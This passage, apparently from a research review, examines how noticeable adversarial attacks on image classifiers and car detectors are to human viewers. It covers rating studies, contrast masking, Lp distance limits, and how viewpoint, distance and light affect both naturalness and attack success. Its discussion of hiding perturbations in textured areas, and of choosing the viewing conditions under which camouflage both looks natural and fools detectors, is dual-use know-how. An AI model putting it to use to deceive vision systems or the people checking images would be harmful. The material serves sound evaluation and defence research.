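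The margin measures how much ratings of unaltered photographs can shift with the choice of raters. It doesn't show how large a difference would make someone report or distrust an image. It was also set in advance only for the later experiments, because its data came from the three colour experiments. Both limits would matter if a result fell close to the margin.

### How the attacks did

None of the results was close. For AdvPP, the most successful attack, real photographs averaged 0.587 and altered images −0.519:

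0.587 − (−0.519) = 1.106, or about 1.11

That is more than five times the margin. The other attacks did worse:

| Attack | Altered images | Real images | Gap | Success against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 | 8.1% |
| ACA | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 | 42.8% |
| SemAdv | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 | 14.2% |
| DA | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 | 45.2% |
| cAdv | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 | 30.8% |
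| NCF | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 | 92.2% |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. In each case, Fazlija and colleagues could easily rule out that altered images looked more real than photographs, but the test against a gap of +0.2 gave a p-value of 1.000. In a one-sided test, a p-value that close to 1 is strong evidence that the true gap is larger than 0.2, so these results are clear failures rather than inconclusive ones.

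AdvPP's average of −0.519 is about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified", so many of its images must have left people in doubt. NCF's average is closer to "definitely modified" than to "probably modified".

Fazlija and colleagues expected newer and more complex attacks to do better. The diffusion attacks mostly did, but SemAdv, the simplest of the six, had a smaller gap than DA.

The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. The researchers could not control the screens people used at home. Ratings varied somewhat with age, but no age group's averages changed the overall conclusion.

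### Did a hardened model make the changes easier to see?

The designers of these attacks could object that Fazlija and colleagues chose an unusually difficult target. The model had been hardened, which means it was trained on adversarial images to resist them. It withstands much of the faint noise that fools an ordinary model, so an attack has to make larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues chose it because they considered it a more realistic and demanding test. But they note that the effects of NCF and cAdv look less pronounced in the papers that introduced them. The designers may have picked flattering examples, or the hardened model may have required stronger changes.

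To check whether their result depended on the hardened model, Fazlija and colleagues ran the altered images through four ordinary models and counted how many models each image fooled. The rank correlations between these counts and people's ratings were close to zero, between −0.16 and 0.08 for the six attacks. They concluded that how visible the changes looked was not specific to the hardened model.

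This check shows that, among images already made to fool the hardened model, those that also fool other models look neither much better nor much worse to people. It doesn't answer the objection that an attack on an ordinary model could have stopped earlier, with a smaller change. Testing that would require new images and new raters. Fazlija and colleagues estimated that the raters would cost about $293 per attack and that ACA alone would take some 124 hours of computing, and they did not run the test.

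A seventh experiment comes closer, using GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that works on a set of other models, without access to the final target, and looks for the smallest sufficient change to each image. Only 108 of its 2,966 images also fooled the hardened model, and 50 people rated those. The altered images had an average rating of −0.518 and the real ones 0.487, a gap of 1.01. So even images made without using the hardened model failed the equivalence test. However, those 108 may have been the images with the largest changes, and people never rated the other 2,858.

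The results are therefore evidence against claims that these attacks are imperceptible in general, but they don't show how the same attacks would look if they only had to fool an ordinary model.

Other kinds of attack may be much harder to see. *IAP* (2025) introduced a patch designed to be invisible. In its study, 28 people with a background in machine learning saw pairs of images, one clean and one altered. They picked out the altered image in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for an older patch. But they could also answer "both look clean", so someone with a faint suspicion could still choose that answer. A forced choice can reveal sensitivity that a freer question misses, as Nartker and colleagues found with people who denied seeing a red line. The 4.2% is consistent with an imperceptible patch, but an equivalence test on ratings or a forced choice would be better evidence.

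### The other images in a session

In SCOOTER, the average rating of real photographs varied between experiments, although the photographs all came from the same pool. It was between 0.92 and 1.03 in the experiments on the four attacks, excluding ACA, with the largest gaps. It was 0.72 in the ACA experiment, 0.59 in the AdvPP experiment and 0.49 in the GA-DMI-FSA experiment, where the altered images were as convincing as AdvPP's.

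A likely explanation is that crude attacks make real photographs easier to recognise. Someone who has seen several pictures with a garish red tint knows what to look for, so a picture without it seems unmodified. When the changes are subtle, any odd shadow could be a clue. People also took longer over each image in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, about 8.3 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 to 6.6 seconds in the other four main experiments. *IAP* describes a similar effect, in which a few participants said that both images in a pair were altered. The researchers put this down to suspicion built up over repeated comparisons.

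The evidence is only suggestive, because each experiment used different people and Fazlija and colleagues did not assign them to attacks at random. The people who saw AdvPP may have been more cautious from the start, which would explain both their slower answers and their lower ratings. Their ratings also varied more with the time of day than those in the other experiments. Chance alone is a less likely explanation, because the difference between 1.03 and 0.59 is more than twice the largest deviation in the simulated groups. But each simulated group contained 50 of the same 61 to 74 people, so these groups differed less from each other than entirely new groups would.

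A direct test would randomly split participants into two groups, show everyone the same real photographs, and mix in crude adversarial images for one group and subtle ones for the other. Studies that give everyone the same mixture cannot detect the effect of the mixture. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), for example, each participant rated 25 original images and 25 from each of three attacks, so all three attacks shared one baseline.

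If the effect is real, researchers can't use a clean baseline from another study. AdvPP's gap would be 1.55 instead of 1.11 if it were measured against the real photographs in the NCF experiment. The effect could also matter for PAN, where only one car in seven had no pattern. A plain car may look especially normal after a series of cars with cartoons and mosaics, which would raise the clean average and make every attack look worse.

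### Fooling the model and fooling people

An attack's success against the model did not predict how well it deceived people. NCF fooled the hardened model with 92.2% of the photographs, but people found its images the easiest to identify as modified. AdvPP fooled the model with only 8.1%, yet it produced the most convincing images of the six attacks.

Fazlija and colleagues' figures seem to show a trade-off between fooling the model and looking unmodified to people, although they describe the two as uncorrelated. Ranking the six attacks by success against the model and by the average rating of their altered images gives a rank correlation of −0.83, so the more effective attacks tended to look worse. With only six attacks, this could still be chance. A trade-off would make sense, though, because an attack that is allowed to change a picture drastically has more ways to fool a model but can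 also leave more visible signs of alteration.

PAN doesn't show the same pattern among its five attacks. When Li and colleagues tested their re-created attacks, a model recognised the car in 77.33% of the clean images, 41.73% of the CAMOU images and 38.27% of the MeshAdv images. MeshAdv was slightly more effective than CAMOU, although people rated it 0.64 points more natural. The harmless paintings also reduced the model's accuracy, to 66.75%.

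## Where in an image does small adversarial noise become visible?

The attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested recolour or redraw large parts of a picture. Older digital attacks add faint noise, and the same noise can be obvious in one part of a picture and invisible in another. It is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel, where many small changes in brightness help hide it. Vision researchers call this effect contrast masking. In these attacks, the context that matters most is therefore the area around each changed pixel.

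*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a work on hiding traceable marks in images, uses contrast masking to decide how strongly to mark each pixel. A map of "just noticeable differences" estimates the largest change people would miss at each point. This estimate is higher where brightness varies steeply nearby. It also depends on how bright the area is, and Elsayed and colleagues noticed that small changes can look larger in dark parts of an image. Colour matters too, because the eye is less sensitive to changes in blue than in red or green.

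However, steep changes in brightness don't always hide noise. *IAP* points out that people are more sensitive to changes along edges than in heavily textured areas. The outline of a white cup against a dark wall is a steep change in brightness, but the cup and wall are both smooth, so there is no texture to hide noise next to the outline.

### Why equal distances can look different

Researchers usually limit noise with a single number, the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′. An image file stores a list of n values from 0 to 255, three for each pixel of a colour picture. *Adversarial Examples* gives the two most common distances:

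L∞ distance = the largest of |x′₁ − x₁|, …, |x′ₙ − xₙ|

L2 distance = √((x′₁ − x₁)² + … + (x′ₙ − xₙ)²)

The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Papers often divide it by 255, so a limit of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8 steps. The L2 distance combines all the changes and gives large ones extra weight. Both distances depend only on the sizes of the changes, not on whether the changed pixels are in the sky or the gravel, or whether they are next to each other or scattered.

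For example, suppose an attack makes the same changes to a strip of four grey pixels in a smooth patch and to another strip in a textured patch (the numbers are invented):

| | Sky | Gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 150, 90, 160, 70 |
| Changes | +8, −8, +8, −8 | +8, −8, +8, −8 |
| Altered values | 208, 192, 208, 192 | 158, 82, 168, 62 |
| Differences between neighbours, before | 0, 0, 0 | 60, 70, 90 |
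| Differences between neighbours, after | 16, 16, 16 | 76, 86, 106 |

Both strips have the same total pixel difference (4 × 8 = 32), L∞ distance (8) and L2 distance (√(4 × 8²) = 16). The noise also increases every difference between neighbouring pixels by 16. This creates stripes in the sky, where there were none, but makes the existing differences in the gravel only 18% to 27% larger, which few people would notice.

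### Early tests with people

In 2018 and 2019, two groups of researchers tested whether images at the same distance from the original look equally close to it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to label small pictures. Each person saw either originals or one of two kinds of altered image. Both kinds were equally far from the originals, but in one the researchers steered the noise to preserve the picture's structure, and in the other they steered it to disrupt the structure. People chose the right label this often for thumbnails of animals and vehicles:

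| Distance (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Originals | Structure preserved | Structure disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A third experiment used handwritten digits and limited the number of changed pixels. A member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average. People gave the original label to these edited digits only 3% of the time. When an attack changed a similar number of pixels, people were correct 97% of the time.

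These experiments show that a distance limit does not guarantee that people will still recognise the object, but they don't show when people first notice noise. The L∞ distance was also large, about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the pictures were only 32 pixels wide.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) directly measured how strong a change to an image must be before people notice it. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time. They stopped when the picture first looked different, and could go back to the original to check. Of the 68 participants, 26 failed attention tests in which the picture suddenly became very noisy, so the analysis covers the other 42.

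Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat picture, either scattered at random or around the cat's eyes. People typically noticed the scattered changes at a strength of 62 steps and the changes around the eyes at 37. The researchers expected this difference because people look at eyes. But the changes around the eyes were also closer together, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

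In the macaw image, people typically noticed noise from a standard attack at an L2 distance of about 1,049. They noticed a slight shift of every pixel value towards mid-grey, which lowers the contrast of the whole picture, only at about 4,402. An even loss of contrast adds little new pattern to smooth areas, so this result fits contrast masking, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

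The border of a changed area can also reveal it. In the panda picture, people noticed changes to a central square at 6 steps, but changes to the whole picture only at 9.5 steps, although the whole picture had almost nine times as many changed values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's outline stood out against the black and white fur.

One study concluded that no Lp distance, including L∞ and L2, matches what people notice. Of the 32 attack papers it surveyed, 27 relied on such distances, and none of them had evidence that the distances suited human vision. Researchers have since tried distances learned by neural networks, and *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that one of these was a good measure of how visible changes to an image are.

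### Hiding noise in textured areas

In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) tested whether texture can hide an attack. They made two adversarial versions of each of 80 photographs. A standard attack spread noise over the whole picture, while their own attack added noise only where the grey values around a pixel varied a lot. Then 35 people saw each original next to itself and next to each adversarial version. They saw each pair for five seconds and answered "identical" or "different".

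People called the hidden noise "identical" more than half the time and the standard noise less than half the time, a very large difference by the usual statistical measures. The researchers required each attack to fool the model with 99% certainty but did not match the two attacks for distance from the original image. Concentrating the noise in fewer pixels generally means changing those pixels more, so texture probably hid noise that was locally stronger.

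In a test by Göpfert and colleagues, people called truly identical pairs "identical" significantly more often than pairs in which one image contained hidden noise. This contradicts the researchers' claim that people did not perceive the noisy images as different from the originals. In the example pictures, the researchers found faint traces around pronounced edges, where one would expect them based on *IAP*.

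In a broader test, *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) re-created 20 attacks and found that most left changes visible to people. Uniform limits are still common. *VIP* (2025), which uses adversarial noise to keep private parts of a picture from AI models, found that an attack with no fixed limit got better computed quality scores than one with a limit of 0.2. It attributes this to uniform limits, which can make noise unnecessarily visible in flat areas.

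### The same limit in recent tests

The usual limit of 8/255 is close to the threshold of what people can see. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the faintest noise tested but fairly consistently detected stronger noise, at limits of up to 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses the same limit but does not claim that the noise is invisible, because close inspection reveals it in a minority of the images.

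Attacks with the same limit can still differ in visibility. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, 10 people each saw 40 images, 10 from each of four attacks with a limit of 16 steps. The researchers told them that half of the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. In fact, all 40 were altered, so if the attacks were equally visible, people would pick about 50% of the images from each. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These figures show how visible the attacks were relative to each other, not how often people would detect them. An L∞ limit is only a maximum, so some attacks may have changed the images less overall.

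Noise is hard to hide on faces because skin is mostly smooth. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* presents AIR, an attack that people could apply to their own photographs to stop face-swapping software from copying their faces. AIR adapts its noise to the texture of each area and also changes the lighting on the face.

In its user study, 72 people aged 20 to 50 sat in front of the same 27-inch screen. Each image appeared for two seconds, and they then had ten seconds to score its artefacts, meaning visible flaws, from 1 ("Certain that there is no artifact") to 5. Scores of 4 and 5 meant strong artefacts that harmed the quality of the image. The originals and each of the three attacks got 1,800 ratings:

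| Images | L∞ limit | Ratings of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | 7.4% |
| AIR | 0.02, plus new lighting | 34.5% |
| CMUA | 0.05 | 61.1% |
| DA | 0.05 | 74.1% |

CMUA and DA could both change each pixel value by up to about 13 steps, yet people found strong artefacts more often with DA. AIR did best, but it could change each value by only up to about 5 steps, so the study doesn't show that AIR hides noise better at equal strength.

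More than a third of the ratings for AIR's images reported strong artefacts, compared with about one in fourteen for the originals, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of its effect on image quality as minimal. A score of 3 also meant visible artefacts on the face, so even more people may have noticed something. The new lighting could be partly responsible, since the volunteers in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* did no better than chance with noise at nearly the same limit as AIR's.

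### Side-by-side images and short viewing times

In *AUV-Fusion*, Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) present an attack that alters product photographs so that an online shop recommends the product more often. They showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of images, each containing an original and an altered image, and asked them to pick the original. Half the pairs came from Amazon's men's clothing and half from the fashion marketplace Tradesy. After five practice trials, the volunteers saw each pair for five seconds, to match how long shoppers typically look at a product.

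A score of 0.5 means people picked the altered image as often as the original. Ling and colleagues report that their attack was harder to detect than the other attacks. But they describe only pairs containing images made with their own attack, so it is unclear how people judged images made with the others.

A score near 0.5 also doesn't prove that the two images looked the same. People may see at once that a shirt is slightly greener in one photograph but have no idea which green is the original. Asking whether the images were "identical or different", as Göpfert and colleagues did, would have revealed that people saw a difference.

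The time available and the question differ a good deal between studies:

| Study | What people saw | Viewing time | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | one image that they changed themselves | self-paced | When does it look different? |
| Göpfert and colleagues | two images | 5 seconds | Are they identical? |
| Ling and colleagues | two images | 5 seconds | Which is the original? |
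| *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* | one image | 2 seconds | How bad are the artefacts? |
| Elsayed and colleagues | one image | about 0.07 seconds | Which of two things is it? |

Seeing two images side by side helps people find tiny changes because they can compare the same spot in both. Someone checking pictures for tampering often has no original, so side-by-side tests can overstate how easily people would catch an attack in practice. With a single image, people have to judge it against what they expect such a picture to look like, so their answers reflect how natural the image looks more than whether the noise is imperceptible.

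Small adversarial noise is harder to notice when people see an image only briefly. The eye sees fine detail only in the centre of its view, so people who have two seconds may never look directly at a noisy corner.

Results for the attack cAdv show how much a study's method can matter. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced the attack, crowd workers saw an original and a recoloured image for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. They chose the recoloured image 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In Fazlija and colleagues' experiment, people rated single images, usually for longer than three seconds, and most cAdv images looked clearly modified to them. The longer viewing time may explain the difference, but these participants had also seen examples of edited pictures, and the attack had to fool a hardened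 model.

### What hurried viewers reveal

Elsayed and colleagues used the shortest viewing time. They tested whether noise designed to mislead models also pushes people towards the wrong category, not whether the images look natural. Their 38 participants saw an image for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering black and white patterns, and then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The short display led people to make enough mistakes for a small effect of the noise to be detectable.

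Visible noise could make people less accurate just by spoiling the picture, so the researchers also showed images with the same noise flipped upside down. These images should look about as noisy, but the flipped noise no longer lines up with the animal's features. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate when the noise was the right way up than when it was flipped. Naturalness ratings would probably have been equally low for both versions, and so would not have shown this difference.

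In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane with noise that pushed models towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the answer that matched the noise more often than chance would predict. The effect was clear only when they answered relatively quickly.

Veerabadran and colleagues' results with much fainter noise support the same conclusion, so a good naturalness score does not rule out this kind of influence.

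## How do viewpoint, distance and light change how natural an attack looks?

The surrounding pixels largely determine how visible digital noise is. How a physical attack looks also depends on the viewer's position and the light, and the attacker usually controls neither. One person may see a painted car from behind at night, while another sees it from the side at noon.

PAN is well suited to studying this because each of its seven conditions appears in the same 384 views. Li and colleagues tested one factor at a time:

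| Factor | Levels | Significant effect? | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | day, night | yes (p < .001) | in brighter light |
| Distance | 5, 8 and 10 metres | yes (p < .001) | farther away |
| Elevation of the camera ("pitch") | 22.5°, 45°, 67.5°, 90° | yes (p < .001) | unclear |
| Direction around the car ("yaw") | eight, 45° apart | yes (p < .001) | unclear |
| Background | crossroads, parking lot | no (p = .588) | – |

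They used one-way analyses of variance, which compare how much the average scores differ between levels with how much scores vary within each level. For the four factors that mattered, nearly all the levels differed significantly from each other.

The two backgrounds must have had similar average scores, because with 1,344 images for each, even an overall difference of a tenth of a point would probably have been significant. Surroundings could still matter, though. Both places are paved urban settings, and a background could make one attack look more natural and another less natural without changing the overall average.

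Li and colleagues also found that changing only the viewing conditions improved naturalness by up to 34.73%, but they do not say which attack or conditions produced this figure. With an improvement that large, an attack that scored 2.40 in poor conditions would score 3.23 in good ones. This 0.83-point rise is larger than the 0.64-point gap between the best-rated and worst-rated attacks in PAN.

However, "up to" means that this was the largest rise among many comparisons, and the largest is usually partly due to chance. Percentages also mean little on a scale that starts at 1. Counted in points above 1, the same rise would be from 1.40 to 2.23, or 59%.

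### Which angles looked best?

Li and colleagues report the highest naturalness at a pitch of 0° and a yaw of 90°. But their supplement doesn't include a pitch of 0°, and it swaps the main paper's counts of pitch and yaw angles.

The attack looks most natural either from directly overhead or from close to a pedestrian's view, depending on how the reported best angles, pitch 0° and yaw 90°, are defined. If they follow the main paper's count, pitch 0° is a direction around the car and yaw 90° is a camera looking straight down. If they follow the supplement, yaw 90° is probably a side view, and pitch 0° may be an error for the lowest elevation, 22.5°.

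Other details conflict on whether "pitch" or "yaw" means direction. The description of the toy-car photographs in PAN-phys uses "pitch" for the eight directions, as the main paper's count does. But the main paper also reports results at yaw angles of 135° and 180°, which can only be directions. Li and colleagues released the images and their scores, so anyone could resolve this by averaging the scores for each camera position. Without that check, the published results show that viewpoint matters but not which viewpoint favours an attacker. From here on, pitch means elevation and yaw means direction, as in the supplement.

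PAN-phys could show whether the effects of viewpoint also appear in photographs, but Li and colleagues left the statistical comparison with the simulated images for future work. The photographs don't differ systematically in distance or light, so they can't confirm the effects of either.

### Does context hide the attack or improve every car?

A higher score at a distance doesn't necessarily mean that distance hides the attack, because a clean car may also look better from farther away. Suppose people give these scores (the numbers are invented):

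| | Near | Far | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked car | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Clean car | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Gap between them | 1.2 | 1.0 | |

The part of the gain that is specific to the attack is the attacked car's gain minus the clean car's gain:

(3.0 − 2.4) − (4.0 − 3.6) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

Distance would have raised any car's naturalness score by 0.4 points, so only 0.2 of the 0.6-point gain is due to the attack. A paper that left out the clean car could misleadingly report that distance made its attack look 25% more natural.

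The clean car matters even more for interpreting the effect of light. PAN's images got lower ratings at night, although darkness might be expected to hide a pattern. The instructions also asked about beauty, so people may have rated dark pictures lower whatever they showed. The lower ratings are therefore no reason to think that people would spot an attack more easily at night.

Li and colleagues have the data needed to separate the two effects. In their supplement, they plot the naturalness of each condition, including clean cars, at each level of each factor. Readers can compare the lines by eye, but the text doesn't give the numbers. The researchers also explain two-way analysis of variance, which can test whether the effect of distance, for instance, depends on which attack the car carries. However, their published results for viewing conditions come from one-way tests and pairwise comparisons,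 and the plots alone can't separate the effects.

A two-way test would still need care, because the scale stops at 5. Suppose four people rate a clean car 3, 4, 4 and 5 from nearby, and each finds it one point more natural from farther away. The person who gave a 5 cannot go higher, so the average rises only from 4.0 to 4.75. If the same people rate an attacked car 2, 2, 3 and 3 from nearby and also find it one point more natural from farther away, the average rises from 2.5 to 3.5. The attacked car seems to gain 0.25 points more from distance, although everyone's impression of both cars improved equally. PAN's clean cars averaged 3.93, which is high enough for this to happen.

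Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that treating such ratings as ordinary numbers can create false interactions or hide real ones, even when several ratings are averaged. In the three psychology journals they surveyed, every article that analysed such ratings treated them this way. Liddell and Kruschke recommend models that estimate an underlying impression and the points at which people move from one rating to the next.

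The problem also affects measures other than ratings. In an example from *Discourse on measurement*, two influences on the strength of a memory may add up but appear to interact when researchers measure the percentage of items people recall.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) shows how useful a control is. The attack used bright stripes of sunlight on the road, which lane-keeping software wrongly detected as lane markings. The researchers showed 60 licensed drivers simulated driving videos and asked them to press the space bar when anything seemed abnormal. The drivers thought the study was about driving in different weather.

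People missed the stripes in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. In the clear-day video without an attack, they raised no alert in 86% of trials, so they responded only slightly more often when the stripes were present. This comparison is rough because the researchers counted responses to the attack only while the stripes were visible.

The higher figure for the wet road is harder to interpret. Reflections may have hidden the stripes, or people may have pressed the key less often in that video for some other reason. The researchers also made a wet-road video without an attack but don't report its alert rate.

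### When the order of the attacks changes

Viewing conditions can also change which of two attacks looks more natural. Li and colleagues found that UPC was more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam was more natural at yaw angles of 135° and 180°, and at 10 metres (p < .001 for both the overall difference and the reversals).

Five attacks form ten pairs, and comparing each pair at all 19 levels of the five factors gives 190 possible comparisons. If there were no true differences, about ten comparisons would still be significant at the usual threshold of .05, but only about 0.2 on average would be at .001. The reversals are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even with so many combinations tested.

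A reversal is also better evidence than an unequal gain. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep using a type of AM-PM* points out that rescaling the measurements can create or remove an interaction if the order of the groups stays the same. Stretching a scale cannot reverse the order of two values. However, Liddell and Kruschke show that averages of ratings can occasionally put two groups in the wrong order, so some doubt remains.

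The overall difference between UPC and AdvCam is puzzling because their published scores, 2.48 and 2.44, are only 0.04 apart. With 384 images per attack, a gap that small could reach p < .001 only if the scores of individual images varied by no more than about 0.2 points, and chance differences between raters would probably cause more variation than that. Perhaps these two scores are for single example images, in which case the true gap could be larger.

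If the gap really is 0.04, small effects of context are enough to reverse it. These invented scores by distance have the same overall averages as the published ones:

| | 5 metres | 8 metres | 10 metres | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPC | 2.30 | 2.45 | 2.69 | 2.48 |
| AdvCam | 2.16 | 2.37 | 2.79 | 2.44 |

Researchers who tested only at 5 metres would conclude that UPC looks more natural, and those who tested only at 10 metres would conclude the opposite. Each group could test both attacks at the same distance, recruit hundreds of people and report highly significant results. With so many possible views, researchers could choose one that favours their own attack. They could also do this by accident if they refined a pattern while looking at it from one position and then tested it from there. Li and colleagues advise researchers to report naturalness in several scenarios.

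Li and colleagues suggest that the reversals come from how an attack's appearance interacts with its context, which describes the effect more than it explains it. One possible reason for an effect of distance comes from research on animals. In *Distance-dependent aposematism and camouflage in the cinnabar moth caterpillar (Tyria jacobaeae, Erebidae)*, Barnett, Cuthill and Scott-Samuel (2018) simulated how a bird would see ten of these caterpillars, which are toxic and have bold orange and black stripes, on the stems of their food plant.

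Close up, the caterpillar's stripes stood out, and a statistical model misclassified only 1% of its colours as the plant's. When Barnett and colleagues blurred the pictures to imitate distance, the stripes began to merge and the figure rose to 13%. It was 30% for the average colours. A pattern that is conspicuous nearby can therefore blend into an unremarkable colour from farther away, while the animal is still visible.

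A fine mosaic on a car could blend in the same way, while a large cartoon would remain recognisable. On a real street the mosaic would blend only at long range, because people with normal eyesight can make out details about 3 millimetres across at 10 metres. Cars looked smaller to PAN's participants than they would on a street. The whole screen filled about 28° of their view, but a typical car seen side-on from five metres away would fill about 50°. Fine detail would disappear at a shorter distance on the screen than on the street, so PAN's distances may not match real ones.

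The effect of distance may also have a simpler explanation. People rated the whole picture, and a car farther from the camera takes up less of it, so an attack's score could improve just because more of the image shows an ordinary street.

### The ten-view protocol

The short test that Li and colleagues proposed for new attacks is called the Physical Naturalness Assessment Protocol (PNAP). To choose its ten views, they started with all of PAN's viewing conditions and removed those that seemed unnecessary, using these rules:

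1. If the seven conditions keep a consistent order at every level of a factor (p < .05), remove the factor and test at any one level.
2. If the order is not consistent but the scores do not differ significantly between levels (p > .05), treat the changes in order as chance and remove the factor.
3. If neither rule applies, compare the levels in pairs and keep the smallest set that meets both criteria.

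These rules removed light, background and distance, leaving the two steepest elevations and five directions (−90°, −45°, 45°, 90° and 135°). Li and colleagues set the distance at 5 metres for simplicity, since the rules implied that any distance would give the same result.

UPC and AdvCam were reported to swap places in the naturalness ranking at 10 metres, but PNAP leaves out that distance. It also leaves out the 180° direction, where the same two attacks swap places, though it keeps 135°.

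The first rule may be responsible. Li and colleagues do not name the test they used to check whether the order was consistent, but a rank correlation would fit. For N conditions, it is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (N × (N² − 1))

If only UPC and AdvCam change places among the seven conditions, each moves by one rank, and the squared differences add up to 2:

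1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (7 × 48) = 1 − 12 ÷ 336 = 0.96

This is close to perfect agreement and clearly significant, so the rule would remove distance despite the reversal. It would still remove distance if the order of the three lowest-rated attacks, AdvCam, DAS and CAMOU, were completely reversed. The squared differences would then add up to 8 and the correlation would be 0.86, which is still significant with seven conditions (p ≈ .02).

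Clean and painted cars also make the order look more stable than it is. If they stay in the top two places, they increase the agreement without helping to compare the attacks. With only the five attacks, one swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.90, which is not significant in an exact two-sided test (p = .083). Including the two harmless conditions can therefore change whether a factor stays in the protocol.

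PNAP can detect large differences between attacks seen from above. Each pattern in the trial got 110 ratings. If ratings vary by about one point, the margin of error for the difference between two patterns is about 0.3 points. That is small enough to separate MeshAdv from CAMOU, but far too large to detect a gap of 0.04.

The trial included only versions of DAS, with no clean car for comparison. At the speed of that trial, showing a clean car in the same ten views would have taken each person less than a minute. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PNAP may not remove every bias, because a new attack could have visual features that none of the attacks in PAN had. Testing at both 5 and 10 metres, and from at least one low elevation, would make those features harder to miss.

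### Naturalness and success against the model

In *CNCA*, looser limits made the patterns look less natural but hide cars from a detector more effectively. Unlike such design choices, viewing conditions can change how a pattern looks and how it affects a model without changing the pattern itself.

To compare naturalness with attack success, Li and colleagues tested the PAN images on a model that had not been used to make the attacks. More natural-looking attacks generally fooled the model less often, but under some viewing conditions the attacks both looked more natural and fooled it more often. They warn that these conditions may be the most dangerous, though they don't name them in the text. They excluded images taken from directly overhead from the pitch comparison because the model could not recognise even a clean car from there. Five of PNAP's ten views use that elevation, so they can't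 show whether an attack fooled this model.

Clean cars are as important for judging success as for judging naturalness. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested several camouflages in CARLA, the simulator used for PAN. It measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds the car and raises few false alarms, so a successful attack lowers it. These are some of the results by elevation, in percent:

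| | 0° | 10° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean car | 97.57 | 99.56 | 96.24 | 45.30 |
| DAS | 93.37 | 99.45 | 95.58 | 45.30 |
| FCA | 93.37 | 64.09 | 39.78 | 3.31 |
| RAUCA | 38.67 | 4.97 | 13.81 | 0 |

At 60°, the detector did as badly with a clean car as with DAS, so DAS added nothing. Without the clean car for comparison, DAS would appear to become much more effective at that angle. The detector's score with RAUCA was also lowest at 60°, but RAUCA reduced detection by 95 points at 10°, compared with 45 at 60°. The researchers explain that tyres and other unpainted parts help a detector recognise a car from lower angles, while little except the camouflaged surface is visible from higher up.

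The ranking of attacks also changed with distance in a test that involved no people. RAUCA hid cars better than another camouflage, ACTIVE, at every distance from 7.5 to 15 metres, but ACTIVE did slightly better at 5 metres.

Light can have an even larger effect. *R-PGA* (2026) tested six camouflages on a toy car at 1:24 scale, from distances equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a full-sized car. Its average precision scores run from 0 to 1:

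| | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean car | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GCAC | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The detector found the clean car equally well in all three kinds of light, so the changes in the other rows come from the camouflages. All six worked worst in low light. GCAC was slightly better than ACTIVE in normal light but lost most of its effect in low light, while ACTIVE still worked fairly well.

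PAN's ratings were also lower at night, which suggests that darkness may make an attack less natural and less effective. However, nobody rated how natural the toy cars looked, and five of the six camouflages worked better in normal light than in strong light. In the simulated tests of *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, RAUCA was more effective at sunset than at noon or night.

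Attacks may also both look more natural and work better at greater distances. PAN's naturalness ratings rose between 5 and 10 metres. Over the same range in the 2025 tests, RAUCA's reduction in detection, compared with a clean car, grew from 43 to 77 points. DAS is the only camouflage in both PAN and those tests. The detector found a car with DAS slightly more easily than a clean car at 5 metres, but slightly less easily at 10 metres. That change is small, and the two studies used different versions of the scene, so it is only weak evidence that DAS becomes more effective as it looks more natural.

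## Does matching the surroundings make an attack look natural?

Attackers can design a pattern for the place where people will see it, though they can't choose where people stand or how bright the day is. Many researchers assume that an attack looks more natural if its colours and textures match the surroundings. They often take this idea from animals, which have two different kinds of disguise.

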